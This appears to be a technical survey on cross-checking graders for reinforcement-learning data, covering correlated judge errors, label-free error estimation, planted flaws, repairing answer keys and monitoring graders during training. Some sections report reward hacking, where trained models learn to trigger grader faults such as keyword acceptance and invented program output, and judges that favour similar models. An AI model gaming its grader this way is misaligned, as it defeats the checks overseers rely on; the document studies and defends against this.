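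Unanimous verdicts matter most for cross-checking because nobody inspects them. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label to 319 items. That label was right for 290 items (90.9 percent) and wrong for the other 29. Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in only about 0.02 percent of such cases.

On some items, the judges' "errors" are probably defensible readings, because the labels are partly a matter of opinion. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people chose the same label. Rewording the prompt or adding randomness barely changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number on MNLI to 1.94.

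### Evidence from mathematics, science and code

Deciding whether one sentence follows from another is very different from checking a calculation, so the figure of 0.39 may not apply to training tasks.

The closest measurement is of repeated verdicts from one judge. For *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) used 150 responses from VerifyBench and 100 from VerifyBench-Hard, the sets of reasoning questions that Yan and colleagues built to test judges. Seven open models judged each response ten times under each of three prompts. On VerifyBench, the correlation between two verdicts on the same response was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The researchers calculated the correlations separately for correct and incorrect responses, so the judges' ability to tell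 the two apart does not inflate them. Different judges should usually be less correlated, because repeated verdicts from one judge share all of that judge's weaknesses.

Most of the evidence on mistakes shared by different models comes from solving problems rather than judging answers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) gave 38 models questions from ten benchmarks, including GSM8K and the AIME competition. For each pair of models, they took the attempts where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They subtracted the matches expected by chance, allowing for each model's accuracy and for how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, the average excess was about 0.14. It was the same for the pairs whose ordinary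 writing was closest in meaning and those whose writing was furthest apart.

Similarity in the models' writing did predict shared errors. Tieman and Markou compressed the texts to measure how much two models' writing had in common as sequences of characters, after removing the effect of which characters they used. The excess in shared errors was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. This measure could help someone choose solvers without labeled data, though Tieman and Markou did not test whether a panel chosen this way makes fewer mistakes.

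Judges may share fewer mistakes in mathematics. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) had nine open models judge solutions to 123 modified olympiad problems and found that, for solutions of the same correctness, their verdicts were nearly independent. It found clear correlations among judges on other data. This difference fits *LLMs as a Jury*, whose panel was unanimously wrong on a few science questions but on no math problems.

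The evidence from coding tasks is less reassuring. In Rajan's audit, a stricter review found that many of the attempts two model reviewers had both called wrong were harmless. Knight and Leveson's result is also relevant, because tests written separately for the same task can misjudge the same unusual input.

Shared mistakes may well be less common in mathematics than in language inference, but the figures vary too much between datasets to borrow one from elsewhere. Measuring the correlation on one's own tasks takes a moderate amount of labeling. In Kohli's data, the estimate of the effective number settled after about 200 items.

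### Which models err alike

Choosing graders from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to another 12,032. In the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. In the second, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

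Models from the same company or with the same base architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and architecture. In the collection of 71 models, a shared company raised agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by more than 13 points. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9 percent of the questions both missed.

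Kohli's judges showed a similar pattern. Each of the three most correlated pairs contained judges from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, partly because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, it overrated weaker models because wrong answers that matched its own were marked correct. It underrated stronger models because their right answers were marked wrong on questions it had missed. An independent solver should therefore be at least as strong as the model it grades, but strong models also make the most similar mistakes, which makes it hard to choose a solver.

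Judges that grade without the answer key have the same weakness. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions. They measured how similar each judge was to each model on a multiple-choice version of the questions, using a variant of Cohen's kappa that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them. This is partly because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

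In one example, a Qwen judge with 72 billion parameters marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. The small Qwen model had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice questions, and the Llama model 51 percent. A judge that resembles the model being trained will tend to accept that model's mistakes, so Goel and colleagues' result is a reason to choose judges whose errors differ from that model's, and to check on the tasks themselves that they do.

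Studies like these may overstate shared mistakes because they count a model as wrong whenever it contradicts the answer key. If the key is wrong, models that agree on the right answer appear to share a mistake. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, show how real shared mistakes and wrong keys can occur together. Among 15 models answering 305 multiple-choice questions, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

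Most of this probably reflects real misconceptions. But the researchers examined the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly and found that two depended on a document missing from the prompt, one was ambiguous, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". So anyone who finds that graders share many errors should check the questions for flaws before attributing the errors to the graders.

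### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published the standard method for estimating graders' error rates from their verdicts alone, which avoids the expense of labels. The method starts by guessing the correct verdict on each task, usually by taking the majority verdict, and calculates each grader's error rates as if those guesses were right. It then uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

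Suppose graders A, B and C judge 100 responses. The last column shows the result of one round.

| A and B | C | Responses | Majority verdict | Probability of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both accept | accept | 40 | correct | 99.7% |
| both accept | reject | 12 | correct | 97.4% |
| one accepts (4 responses each) | accept | 8 | correct | 73.4% |
| one accepts (4 responses each) | reject | 8 | incorrect | 22.9% |
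| both reject | accept | 12 | incorrect | 2.1% |
| both reject | reject | 20 | incorrect | 0.2% |

The majority verdict labels 60 responses correct and 40 incorrect. If we take those labels as true, A and B each accept 56 of the 60 correct responses (93.3 percent) and 4 of the 40 incorrect ones (10 percent). C accepts 48 of the 60 (80 percent) and 12 of the 40 (30 percent), so it looks less reliable.

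Now take a response that A and C accept and B rejects. Multiplying the share of responses in each class by the graders' rates gives a weight for each possibility:

- If it is correct, the weight is 0.6 × 0.933 × 0.067 × 0.8 = 0.0299.
- If it is incorrect, the weight is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0108.

The probability that the response is correct is 0.0299 / (0.0299 + 0.0108), or 73 percent. When A and B accept and C rejects, the probability is 97 percent, because C's rejection counts for less. In the next round, the new probabilities replace the majority labels. C's estimated false positive rate rises from 30 to 35 percent and its false negative rate from 20 to 23 percent, which reduces its influence further.

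Multiplying the rates in this way is valid only under conditional independence, which means that once the truth is fixed, one grader's error doesn't change the probability that another errs. Suppose A and B are the same model under two names, so their verdicts always match. They are right on 80 percent of responses, while C is right on 90 percent and its errors are independent of theirs. The majority verdict always matches A and B's, so the method estimates their error rate as zero. C disagrees with them on 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 percent of responses, and the method counts every disagreement as C's mistake, so it rates the most accurate grader as the worst. Further rounds don't change these estimates, because they already fit the verdicts perfectly.

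Real judges can cause problems that are nearly as serious. Zhang and Martinez fitted a model of this type to repeated verdicts from seven judges, with three prompts and two test sets. The model's 95 percent interval for the false positive rate excluded the rate calculated from human labels in all 42 combinations. The model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 31 percentage points. A judge that gives the same verdict ten times looks reliable if one assumes the verdicts are independent.

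The researchers then added a parameter for the correlation between verdicts. On VerifyBench, the interval for the false positive rate now contained the true value in 19 of 21 combinations, and the typical error over all 42 fell to 13 points. This version needs at least five verdicts per response, and in simulations it substantially underestimated the error rates when the correlation was 0.75 or higher. It also models repeated verdicts from one judge, which a single correlation can reasonably summarize, whereas each pair of graders in a panel can have a different correlation.

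### What agreement cannot determine

A better statistical model cannot remove the difficulty entirely. Chen and colleagues prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that if graders' errors can depend on each other in any way, their verdicts alone are compatible with every possible answer. For flagging, this means that the share of flawed tasks could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the same pattern of flags could occur among flawed tasks and among sound ones.

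That case is extreme, and nobody would use graders that useless. But assuming that graders flag flawed tasks at least as often as sound ones doesn't rule it out, because they could still flag both equally often, and any share of flawed tasks would remain possible. Ruling it out requires outside evidence about how accurate the flags are, such as a sample that people have checked.

With that evidence, the flag rate does limit the answer. Let *w* be the share of tasks flagged and θ (theta) the share that are flawed. Suppose the outside evidence supports a sensitivity (another name for recall) of at least *a*, and a specificity of at least *b*. Specificity is the share of sound tasks that the rule leaves unflagged. Then

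(w + b − 1) / b ≤ θ ≤ w / a

Suppose a rule flags 8 percent of tasks, with a sensitivity of at least 70 percent and a specificity of at least 95 percent.

- For the upper limit, the rule flags at least 70 percent of the flawed tasks, so 0.7θ can be no more than 0.08. The flawed share is therefore at most 0.08 / 0.7, or 11.4 percent.
- For the lower limit, the rule flags at most all of the flawed tasks and 5 percent of the sound ones. So 0.08 can be no more than θ + 0.05(1 − θ), and the flawed share is at least 0.03 / 0.95, or 3.2 percent.

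Between 316 and 1,143 of 10,000 tasks are flawed. If 1,143 are flawed, every flag is right and the rule misses 343 flawed tasks. If 316 are flawed, the rule misses none, but only 39 percent of its flags are right. Chen and colleagues show that for a simple yes-or-no flag, these three numbers can't give a narrower range.

The lower limit depends on the rule's minimum specificity, and the upper limit on its minimum sensitivity. If the specificity were known only to be at least 90 percent, false flags alone could account for the whole 8 percent, and the lower limit would be zero. If it were at least 99 percent, the lower limit would rise to 7.1 percent. A second rule that flags 3 percent of tasks, with a sensitivity of at least 40 percent and a specificity of at least 99 percent, implies a flawed share between 2.0 and 7.5 percent. The true share must lie in both rules' ranges, which narrows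 it to between 3.2 and 7.5 percent. This holds however strongly the rules' errors are correlated. If the two ranges did not overlap, at least one of the accuracy figures would have to be wrong.

*a* and *b* should be conservative bounds, rather than best estimates, from a checked sample of the same kind of tasks.

### Methods that combine graders without labels

Several methods nevertheless combine graders without any labels, and some work well. They do so by assuming more than Chen and colleagues do.

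FUSE assumes that more than half of the graders are better than chance and that any three graders err nearly independently, given the correct verdict. If three graders err independently, the covariances among their scores (how the scores vary together) follow a particular pattern. FUSE adjusts each grader's cutoff for accepting a response to keep departures from that pattern small. It then estimates the graders' error rates from the covariances and uses those rates to learn how much weight to give each grader.

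Lee and colleagues tested this by choosing the best of 100 responses to each question, with up to 33 graders. The results on MATH-500 were:

| Way of choosing | Large Llama model (70 billion parameters) | Small Llama model (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 78.0% | 49.9% |
| Highest average score | 92.4% | 75.2% |
| FUSE | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| Logistic regression, with labels for 5% of questions | 96.2% | 88.0% |

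FUSE clearly beat a plain average for the small model. Across five benchmarks, it won 27 of 40 comparisons with methods that used labels, although not the ones in this table. It tied with the plain average on the olympiad problems, where the graders were almost independent and about equally good. On very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it reached 54.3 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for a random choice.

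An older method that assumed independence did worse than the plain average in 7 of 10 settings, so the adjustment for dependence matters. But FUSE's check can only reveal some kinds of dependence. If all the graders accept the same tempting wrong answer, their scores can still fit the expected pattern perfectly, but the pattern then reflects which answers the graders accept rather than which are correct. The check passes, and the wrong answer gets a high score.

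Choosing one good response is also easier than finding flawed tasks, because it requires only that a correct response usually score above the incorrect ones. Lee and colleagues treated the answer keys as correct throughout. They suggest using FUSE to audit keys, but they did not test this use.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) combines the scores of judges that give ratings instead of verdicts. It assumes that each item has a single underlying quality and that, once this quality is fixed, the judges' ratings are independent. It gives more weight to judges whose ratings rise steeply with the estimated quality. Ahn compared the combined ratings with human ratings of summaries, dialogue and translation. For summaries, AGORA's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.556, against 0.521 for a plain average and 0.555 for Dawid and Skene's method. With only 50 summaries, AGORA reached 0.550 and Dawid and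 Skene's method 0.529, because AGORA has fewer quantities to estimate.

AGORA works well even with noisy judges. When Ahn added up to eight judges that gave random ratings, the plain average fell from 0.536 to 0.436 on summaries, while AGORA stayed above 0.54. But random ratings are independent, so this test doesn't show how AGORA handles shared mistakes. If most of the judges preferred long summaries, AGORA's quality estimates would partly reflect length, and it would give less weight to a judge without that preference. Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work.

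These methods are a sensible way to rank tasks for review or reduce a poor grader's influence. Their estimates should not replace checked labels for estimating how many flaws the whole panel has missed.

### Graders that use different information

Using a model from a different company or changing the prompt does little to reduce shared mistakes, so it is better to change what the grader relies on. A program that runs the code or substitutes an answer into an equation does not depend on a model's sense of what looks right. In Rajan's audit, running the new tests exposed faulty ones that a judge had approved. A second judge might have approved them for the same reasons.

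A second grader whose errors are independent of the first's can be useful even if it is less accurate. Suppose the first grader errs on 10 percent of responses, and the second could be either another judge that also errs on 10 percent, with errors that have a 0.39 correlation with the first's, or a program that errs independently on 20 percent. Both graders would be wrong on 4.5 percent of responses with the second judge, compared with 2 percent with the program. The program would require more reviewing, because the graders would disagree on 26 percent of responses instead of 11 percent.

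It is easy to overestimate independence here too. If a model writes the program, any misreading of the question may carry over into it. In the marble task, if the model misses that Mia keeps the first marble, its program will put the marble back. A person should check the program's assumptions against the question, which is usually quicker than checking the answer.

Withholding the answer key removes another shared source of error, but it helps only if the grader can do the task without the key. When Zhang and Martinez withheld the key on VerifyBench-Hard, all seven judges accepted incorrect responses at least as often as correct ones. Yan and colleagues had chosen those responses because strong judges disagreed about them, so judges would probably do better on ordinary tasks. Still, the result violates the assumption behind all the label-free methods above that graders are mostly better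 than chance.

### Planted flaws

A team can also measure its blind spots by adding flaws on purpose. It takes tasks that people have confirmed are sound, changes some of the keys, questions or checkers, and runs the whole procedure without telling the reviewers which tasks it changed. The share of planted flaws that the procedure catches estimates its sensitivity, the value of *a* in the limits above. If the procedure catches 70 of 100 flaws, the 95 percent interval for its sensitivity runs from 60 to 79 percent. To support a claim that sensitivity is at least 70 percent, it would have to catch about 80 of the 100.

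Real flaws may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Judging Against the Reference* found that GPT-4o ignored a random wrong key far more often than a plausible one, so testing such a judge with randomly altered keys would overstate how well it notices errors. Random keys also avoid the problem of shared mistakes, since any competent solver will contradict the marble task's key if it is changed to 5/17.

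A harder test is to replace the key with the wrong answer models give most often, which is 3/32 for the marble task. If the solvers agree with that key, the team has found a flaw that its procedure would miss. Reporting the two kinds of planted flaw separately helps, because the catch rate for random keys shows whether the procedure works at all, and the catch rate for common mistakes shows how much it depends on the solvers being right.

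### Human checks of unanimous cases

Planted flaws show how the procedure handles mistakes that someone anticipated. To find the mistakes no one anticipated, people have to examine tasks on which every grader agreed. Any audit sample should include enough of these tasks to put a useful upper limit on how often all the graders miss a flaw.

Suppose the graders agree that 8,500 of 10,000 tasks are sound and disagree about the other 1,500. Reviewers check all 1,500 and find 300 flawed. They also check a random 150 of the 8,500 and find no flaws. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 2 percent of the 8,500, or 170 tasks, could still be flawed. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the dataset has between 300 and about 470 flawed tasks. This estimate doesn't assume anything about how the graders' errors are related.

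We can learn a lot about the dataset from the sample, but little about any one task in it. Zhang and Martinez found the same when they gave their statistical model the true labels for 10 percent of responses. Where judges were better than chance, the average error in the estimated share of correct responses fell from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. They chose the labeled responses so that the mix of correct and incorrect ones matched the whole set, which makes the improvement look larger than it would with a simple random sample. The model did not get better at identifying which of the remaining responses were correct.

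People share mistakes too. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the language-inference items were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That is about twice the figure for the nine models, though the comparison favors people because the human majority's label was treated as correct. Reviewers should solve a task before they see the key or the graders' answers, since a confident wrong answer can persuade a person as easily as it persuades a model judge. Where possible, a second reviewer should use a different method.

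When reviewers find a mistake that all the graders made, it may help them find others. In Kohli's MNLI data, about half of the errors on items that all nine judges got wrong were false claims of contradiction, although only 16.5 percent of the items were real contradictions. If a check of tasks on which the graders all agreed turns up two answer keys that are wrong because they don't account for a marble kept out of the jar, the team should search the dataset for every problem about drawing without replacement.

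## Deciding whether to repair, relabel or remove a flagged task

Once reviewers know why the graders disagreed, the cause largely determines what to do with the task.

| What the reviewers found | Action | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The task is sound and the flag was false | Keep it | Record the review so that nobody repeats it |
| The checker misreads some answers | Fix the checker and leave the task alone | Regrade every saved response in the dataset |
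| The key is wrong | Correct the key | Regrade the task's responses |
| The key lists only some of the valid answers | Add the others | Regrade the task's responses |
| The statement has two readings | Rewrite the statement | Collect new responses |
| Nobody can settle the right answer | Set the task aside as uncertain | Record what would settle it |
| A repair would change what the task tests, or cost more than a new task | Remove it | Check how removals change the training set |

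A fix to the checker can change verdicts on tasks that nobody flagged, so the team should regrade the whole dataset and read a sample of the changed verdicts. In the marble task, a new rule that parses "3 out of 28" as a fraction should turn five rejections into acceptances and leave the other eleven verdicts unchanged. Accepting any response that contains the key would also fix those five, but it would accept a response that mentions 3/28 but gives 3/32 as its final answer.

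An incomplete answer key may need an instruction as well as more answers. If the key to the square-root task lists both 7 and −7, it should also include a note that either one is enough. Otherwise, a judge may reject a response that gives only one.

If both the statement and the key need work, the statement comes first, because a key can only be right for a particular question.

### Verified, revised and uncertain questions

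Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects. They sorted the questions into three groups:

- 668 verified questions stayed as they were. Outside experts had checked each one, several models had attempted it eight times, and a second group of experts had made the final decision.
- 1,143 revised questions had a fault that experts could correct. Two teams separately proposed changes to the statement, then the worked solution, then the answer. Final reviewers chose or combined the proposals, editing as little as possible and preserving what the question was meant to test.
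- 689 uncertain questions remained unresolved, for example because experts disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption. Each has a label for the source of the doubt and another for the expertise needed to resolve it.

A training team can use the same three groups. The uncertain group lets reviewers who can't settle a question avoid guessing at an answer key or deleting the task. Uncertain tasks should stay out of training, but labeling them lets a suitable expert return to them later.

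The revised group is larger than the number of questions with wrong grades, because some revisions changed only the worked solution. On questions whose statement or answer changed, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14 to 52 percent. This suggests that many of the original answer keys were wrong, but it doesn't independently confirm the new ones, because reviewers used models' answers as part of their evidence.

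It can be hard to choose between changing a task's answer key and changing its question, as one revision shows. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used for both. The original answer was "less than 1", because different hardware routines produce slightly different probabilities. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is right in theory. Because the original answer was defensible under one reading of the question, adding "ignoring rounding errors" to the question would have been safer than changing the key alone.

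### A cross-check of supposedly wrong answers

Zhu and Kang wanted to measure how wrong keys affect training, so they needed math problems whose keys were all wrong. They began with a set that other researchers had built from a model's incorrect answers. When they inspected 20 of these answers, 8 turned out to be correct. They then checked the whole set in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original key and listed all the valid answers. It found that the original key was incomplete for 9.0 percent of the set.
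2. Math-Verify compared the supposedly wrong answer with every answer on the list.
3. GPT-5 judged the answers that still looked wrong, in case one was equivalent to a valid answer in a form that Math-Verify had missed.
4. People inspected 100 random results. When they found a mistake by the judge, they added that type of mistake to its instructions, ran it again and drew a new sample.

The procedure removed 16.4 percent of the set and left 12,769 problems. (Eight in 20 would be a surprisingly high count if the true share were 16.4 percent, but a sample that small is a poor guide.)

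The final sample of 100 contained no mistakes. Zhu and Kang conclude with 95 percent confidence that the judge's error rate is below 3 percent, which matches the 3/*n* rule. (If the error rate were exactly 3 percent, a sample of 100 would contain no mistakes with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8 percent.) They needed a new sample because a clean result on the old one, after they changed the instructions, might only have shown that they had fixed the mistakes they already knew about. The 3 percent limit also assumes that the people checking the judge made no mistakes.

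The same steps need more care when the goal is to repair keys. If GPT-5 Pro listed an invalid answer, Zhu and Kang might have discarded a problem unnecessarily, which would do little harm, but a team that added that answer to a key would reward wrong responses. The model's list is a good source of candidate answers, but someone should confirm each one before adding it to the key.

### What wrong keys cost

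Zhu and Kang trained a 7-billion-parameter math model on the cleaned set of wrong keys and compared it with one trained on correct keys. The wrong keys lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another math competition. The model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box.

With the wrong keys, however, the model's training rewards averaged 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because the wrong keys came from mistakes the model already tended to make. High rewards are therefore no evidence that the keys are right.

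The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10 percent of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all were wrong. With 2 or 3 percent wrong, the loss would presumably be less than a point, which could be hard to detect in a single training run. When half the keys were wrong, five alternatives to plain GRPO all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct keys, so changing the training algorithm was not a substitute for fixing the keys.

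These wrong keys were artificial, so Zhu and Kang also studied real annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model answers by writing a database query. They reviewed 600 randomly chosen training questions and corrected 372 of them (62 percent). One researcher proposed each correction, a second checked it, and another joined the two times they disagreed. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected questions than when trained on the originals.

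Few datasets have errors in 62 percent of their tasks, so most teams should expect a smaller gain. The experiment also compared repairing the flawed tasks with leaving them in, but did not test removing them. Training on only the 228 questions that needed no correction would have shown how much of the gain required repair.

### Why training sometimes tolerates errors

Other experiments found much smaller losses. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for its whole group of responses with probability *p*. The final score was within 1 point of the score from clean training for *p* up to 20 percent, and about 2 points lower at 30 percent. When *p* was 20 percent, the 95 percent interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain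 of 1.8, so the loss could be larger than measured.

The arithmetic of GRPO explains much of this. Reversing every reward in a group changes the sign of every advantage, so a response with advantage *A* gets −*A* instead. Its average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

With *p* at 30 percent, the average is 0.4*A*. Learning is weaker but still goes in the right direction.

If 20 percent of the keys are wrong, the errors do not average out like this, because those tasks get the wrong rewards every time. In Plesner and colleagues' experiment with *p* at 20 percent, each problem gets the right rewards four times out of five. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors. They also trained with model judges that predicted the test results and whose mistakes can depend on the response. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter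 judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for clean training. They did only one training run with each judge.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model can learn to trigger a grader's errors. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, which a program can grade perfectly, and added one fault at a time to the grader.

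| Fault added to the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Collapses |

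The model learned to avoid a format that the grader rejected, and then continued to improve. When the grader accepted near misses, almost every response earned a reward by about step 50, which left the model little to learn from.

The two keywords had different effects because they led the model to behave differently. A model that began with "Certainly!" still worked through the sum, but one that used "python" wrote something like a program and invented the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python", compared with 85.6 percent for clean training. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the grader initially accepted very few wrong answers, so a low error rate before training does not rule out collapse.

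Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile the studies in their survey. Random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that the model can learn to trigger may cause training to plateau or collapse. Persistent errors that the model can't exploit, including wrong answer keys, lower accuracy gradually or have little effect. They argue that Plesner and colleagues reached a different conclusion from Zhu and Kang because the two groups studied different kinds of error.

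This explanation doesn't fit every result. Rahman and colleagues replaced keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, much as Zhu and Kang did, but accuracy usually stayed close to that of clean training when up to 30 percent of the keys were wrong. Qwen models kept their gains in math and science at 70 percent, while Llama models deteriorated at 50 percent. The conflict may be partly in how the results are described, since a loss of 1.5 points can be called either damage or "close to clean". The choice of models and problems may explain the rest. A team can't assume that its own model will tolerate wrong keys as well as the Qwen models did.

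### Which flaws to fix first

The most urgent faults let a model earn rewards on many tasks without solving them. For example, a judge might accept an opening phrase as an answer, or a numerical tolerance might be wide enough to accept rough guesses. These faults may produce few flags at first because the model has not yet learned to exploit them. Testing judges on empty answers and checkers on near misses before training is therefore safer than waiting for flags.

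Some false positives are less dangerous. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi examined programming tests that accepted wrong solutions written as honest attempts, with no common trick behind them. They report that the weak tests raised training rewards by 8.37 points but barely affected accuracy on new problems, and that the wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the problem. The researchers could predict where the tests would reward wrong code by checking 16 responses per task before training.

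Wrong answer keys that match some of the model's responses are the next most urgent fault, because training reinforces those wrong answers. A checker that rejects correct answers throughout a subject is about as urgent, because the model can't avoid the error by changing how it formats its answers. Gupta and Joshi report that this kind of fault can also make training plateau.

Fixing occasional rejections of correct answers can usually wait, and so can fixing answer keys so garbled that no response matches them. These flaws waste computation and slow learning, but they give the model nothing to exploit. If one small change to the checker would fix thousands of such rejections, though, it makes sense to make that change first.

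### How removal changes the training set

Deleting every flagged task is quick, but it leaves the model with less practice on hard problems and on answers in unusual forms, such as intervals or long expressions. Graders disagree more often on both, so more of these tasks are deleted. On hard problems, solvers make more mistakes and judges reject more correct responses.

Suppose a team applies the loose flagging rule, which flagged 568 of 10,000 tasks, and an audit provides the following estimates:

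| Difficulty | Sound tasks | Sound tasks flagged | Flawed tasks | Flawed tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4,930 | 20 (0.4%) | 70 | 40 |
| Medium | 3,370 | 70 (2.1%) | 130 | 88 |
| Hard | 1,300 | 198 (15.2%) | 200 | 152 |
| All | 9,600 | 288 (3.0%) | 400 | 280 |

Deleting every flagged task removes 5.7 percent of all tasks but 23 percent of the hard ones, so the share of hard tasks in the dataset falls from 15.0 to 12.2 percent. Some of that change is desirable, because hard tasks were more often flawed. But deletion also unintentionally removes sound tasks, at a rate of 15.2 percent for hard tasks and 0.4 percent for easy ones.

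If reviewers instead kept the 288 sound tasks, repaired 210 of the flawed ones and removed the other 70, the dataset would have 9,930 tasks. Even if 42 of the 70 removed tasks were hard, hard tasks would make up 14.7 percent of the dataset.

The team should make the same comparison for subject, source, type of answer and length of solution. A table of counts before and after is usually enough. When there is enough data, the team should also compare combinations, such as subject and difficulty, because a set can keep its share of geometry problems while losing most of the hard ones.

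If the team measures difficulty by the share of responses that the original grader accepted, an easy task with a wrong key will look hard, because the grader rejects nearly every correct response. Deleting it will then look like the loss of a hard task. Difficulty ratings from the source avoid this problem. The team can also recalculate acceptance rates on the audit sample after correcting its keys and checkers.

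*HLE-Verified* found much more uncertainty in some subjects than in others. Among the questions that did not pass the first stage unchanged, more than 92 percent of the mathematics statements were valid, compared with only 22 to 27 percent in engineering and the humanities, where reviewers marked most of the rest uncertain rather than wrong. Zhai and colleagues also limited repairs to five subjects in which experts could check answers reliably. A test containing only the verified and revised questions would therefore lean towards those subjects.

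If removing tasks has changed the mix too much, it is best to add new tasks of the kind that is now underrepresented. Sampling the remaining tasks of that kind more often restores the proportions but not the variety, and it increases the effect of any flaws in them on training. Keeping doubtful tasks just to preserve the proportions is hard to justify, especially if their grader accepts wrong answers.

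### Repeating the checks during training

The initial cross-check tests the graders only on responses from before training. As the model changes, it may give kinds of answers that none of the graders has graded before. For example, the judges that Zhou and colleagues tested missed more errors when a stronger model had written the response. Gupta and Joshi quote a drop from 68 to 17 percent in the share of wrong responses rejected. That test compared different models, so the change within one training run could be smaller.

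In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe a grader that became more misleading during training. They trained a model to pose as a customer and talk to an airline's booking assistant. The model earned rewards when the assistant broke any of 20 rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before changing a booking. Programs checked 16 of the rules, and a model judge helped check the other four, including the confirmation rule.

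As training with GRPO continued, the number of confirmation violations that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a program that looked for booking changes without prior confirmation found none. The assistant rarely changed a booking, so there was seldom anything to confirm. The judge's count alone would have suggested that the model was getting better at exposing a serious fault in the assistant.

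Human labels also suggested that the judge was at fault. Two of the researchers separately labeled 208 cases covering the four rules and disagreed on only one. The judge matched their shared verdict in 39.6 percent of cases and was wrong every time it reported a confirmation violation. It had seemed reliable in an earlier test because it repeated its own verdict more than 90 percent of the time.

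The fault was in the grader, so rewriting the customer scenarios would not have helped. When Mishra and colleagues scored all the models again using only programs, the best models had broken 55 percent of the rules instead of 60 percent, and the ranking of methods did not change. The false reports did not increase when the researchers trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. A grader that seems safe with one training method may therefore be exploited under another.

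To catch this kind of problem, a team can regularly regrade a fixed set of responses from before training and a fresh sample from the current model. At least one grader should not be used to compute rewards and, if possible, should work differently from the one that is.

| Where disagreement rises | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| In the fixed set | A grader has changed, for example through a software update | Its version, prompt and settings |
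| In new responses to many tasks, with a common feature | The model is exploiting the reward grader, or a grader can't read a new format | Responses that contain the feature |
| In new responses to a few tasks | Those tasks have flaws that earlier responses did not reveal | The key, statement and tests for each task |

If the reward grader accepts more and more responses that the other grader rejects, the model may be exploiting the reward grader. The opposite pattern suggests that the reward grader is rejecting correct answers in a form the model has started to use.

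Each fresh sample should draw its responses from different tasks, since responses to the same task tend to be graded alike. With 200 responses per check, a rise in disagreement from 5 to 12 percent is unlikely to be due to chance, but a rise from 5 to 7 percent easily could be. People should read some of the disputed responses before anyone changes the dataset.

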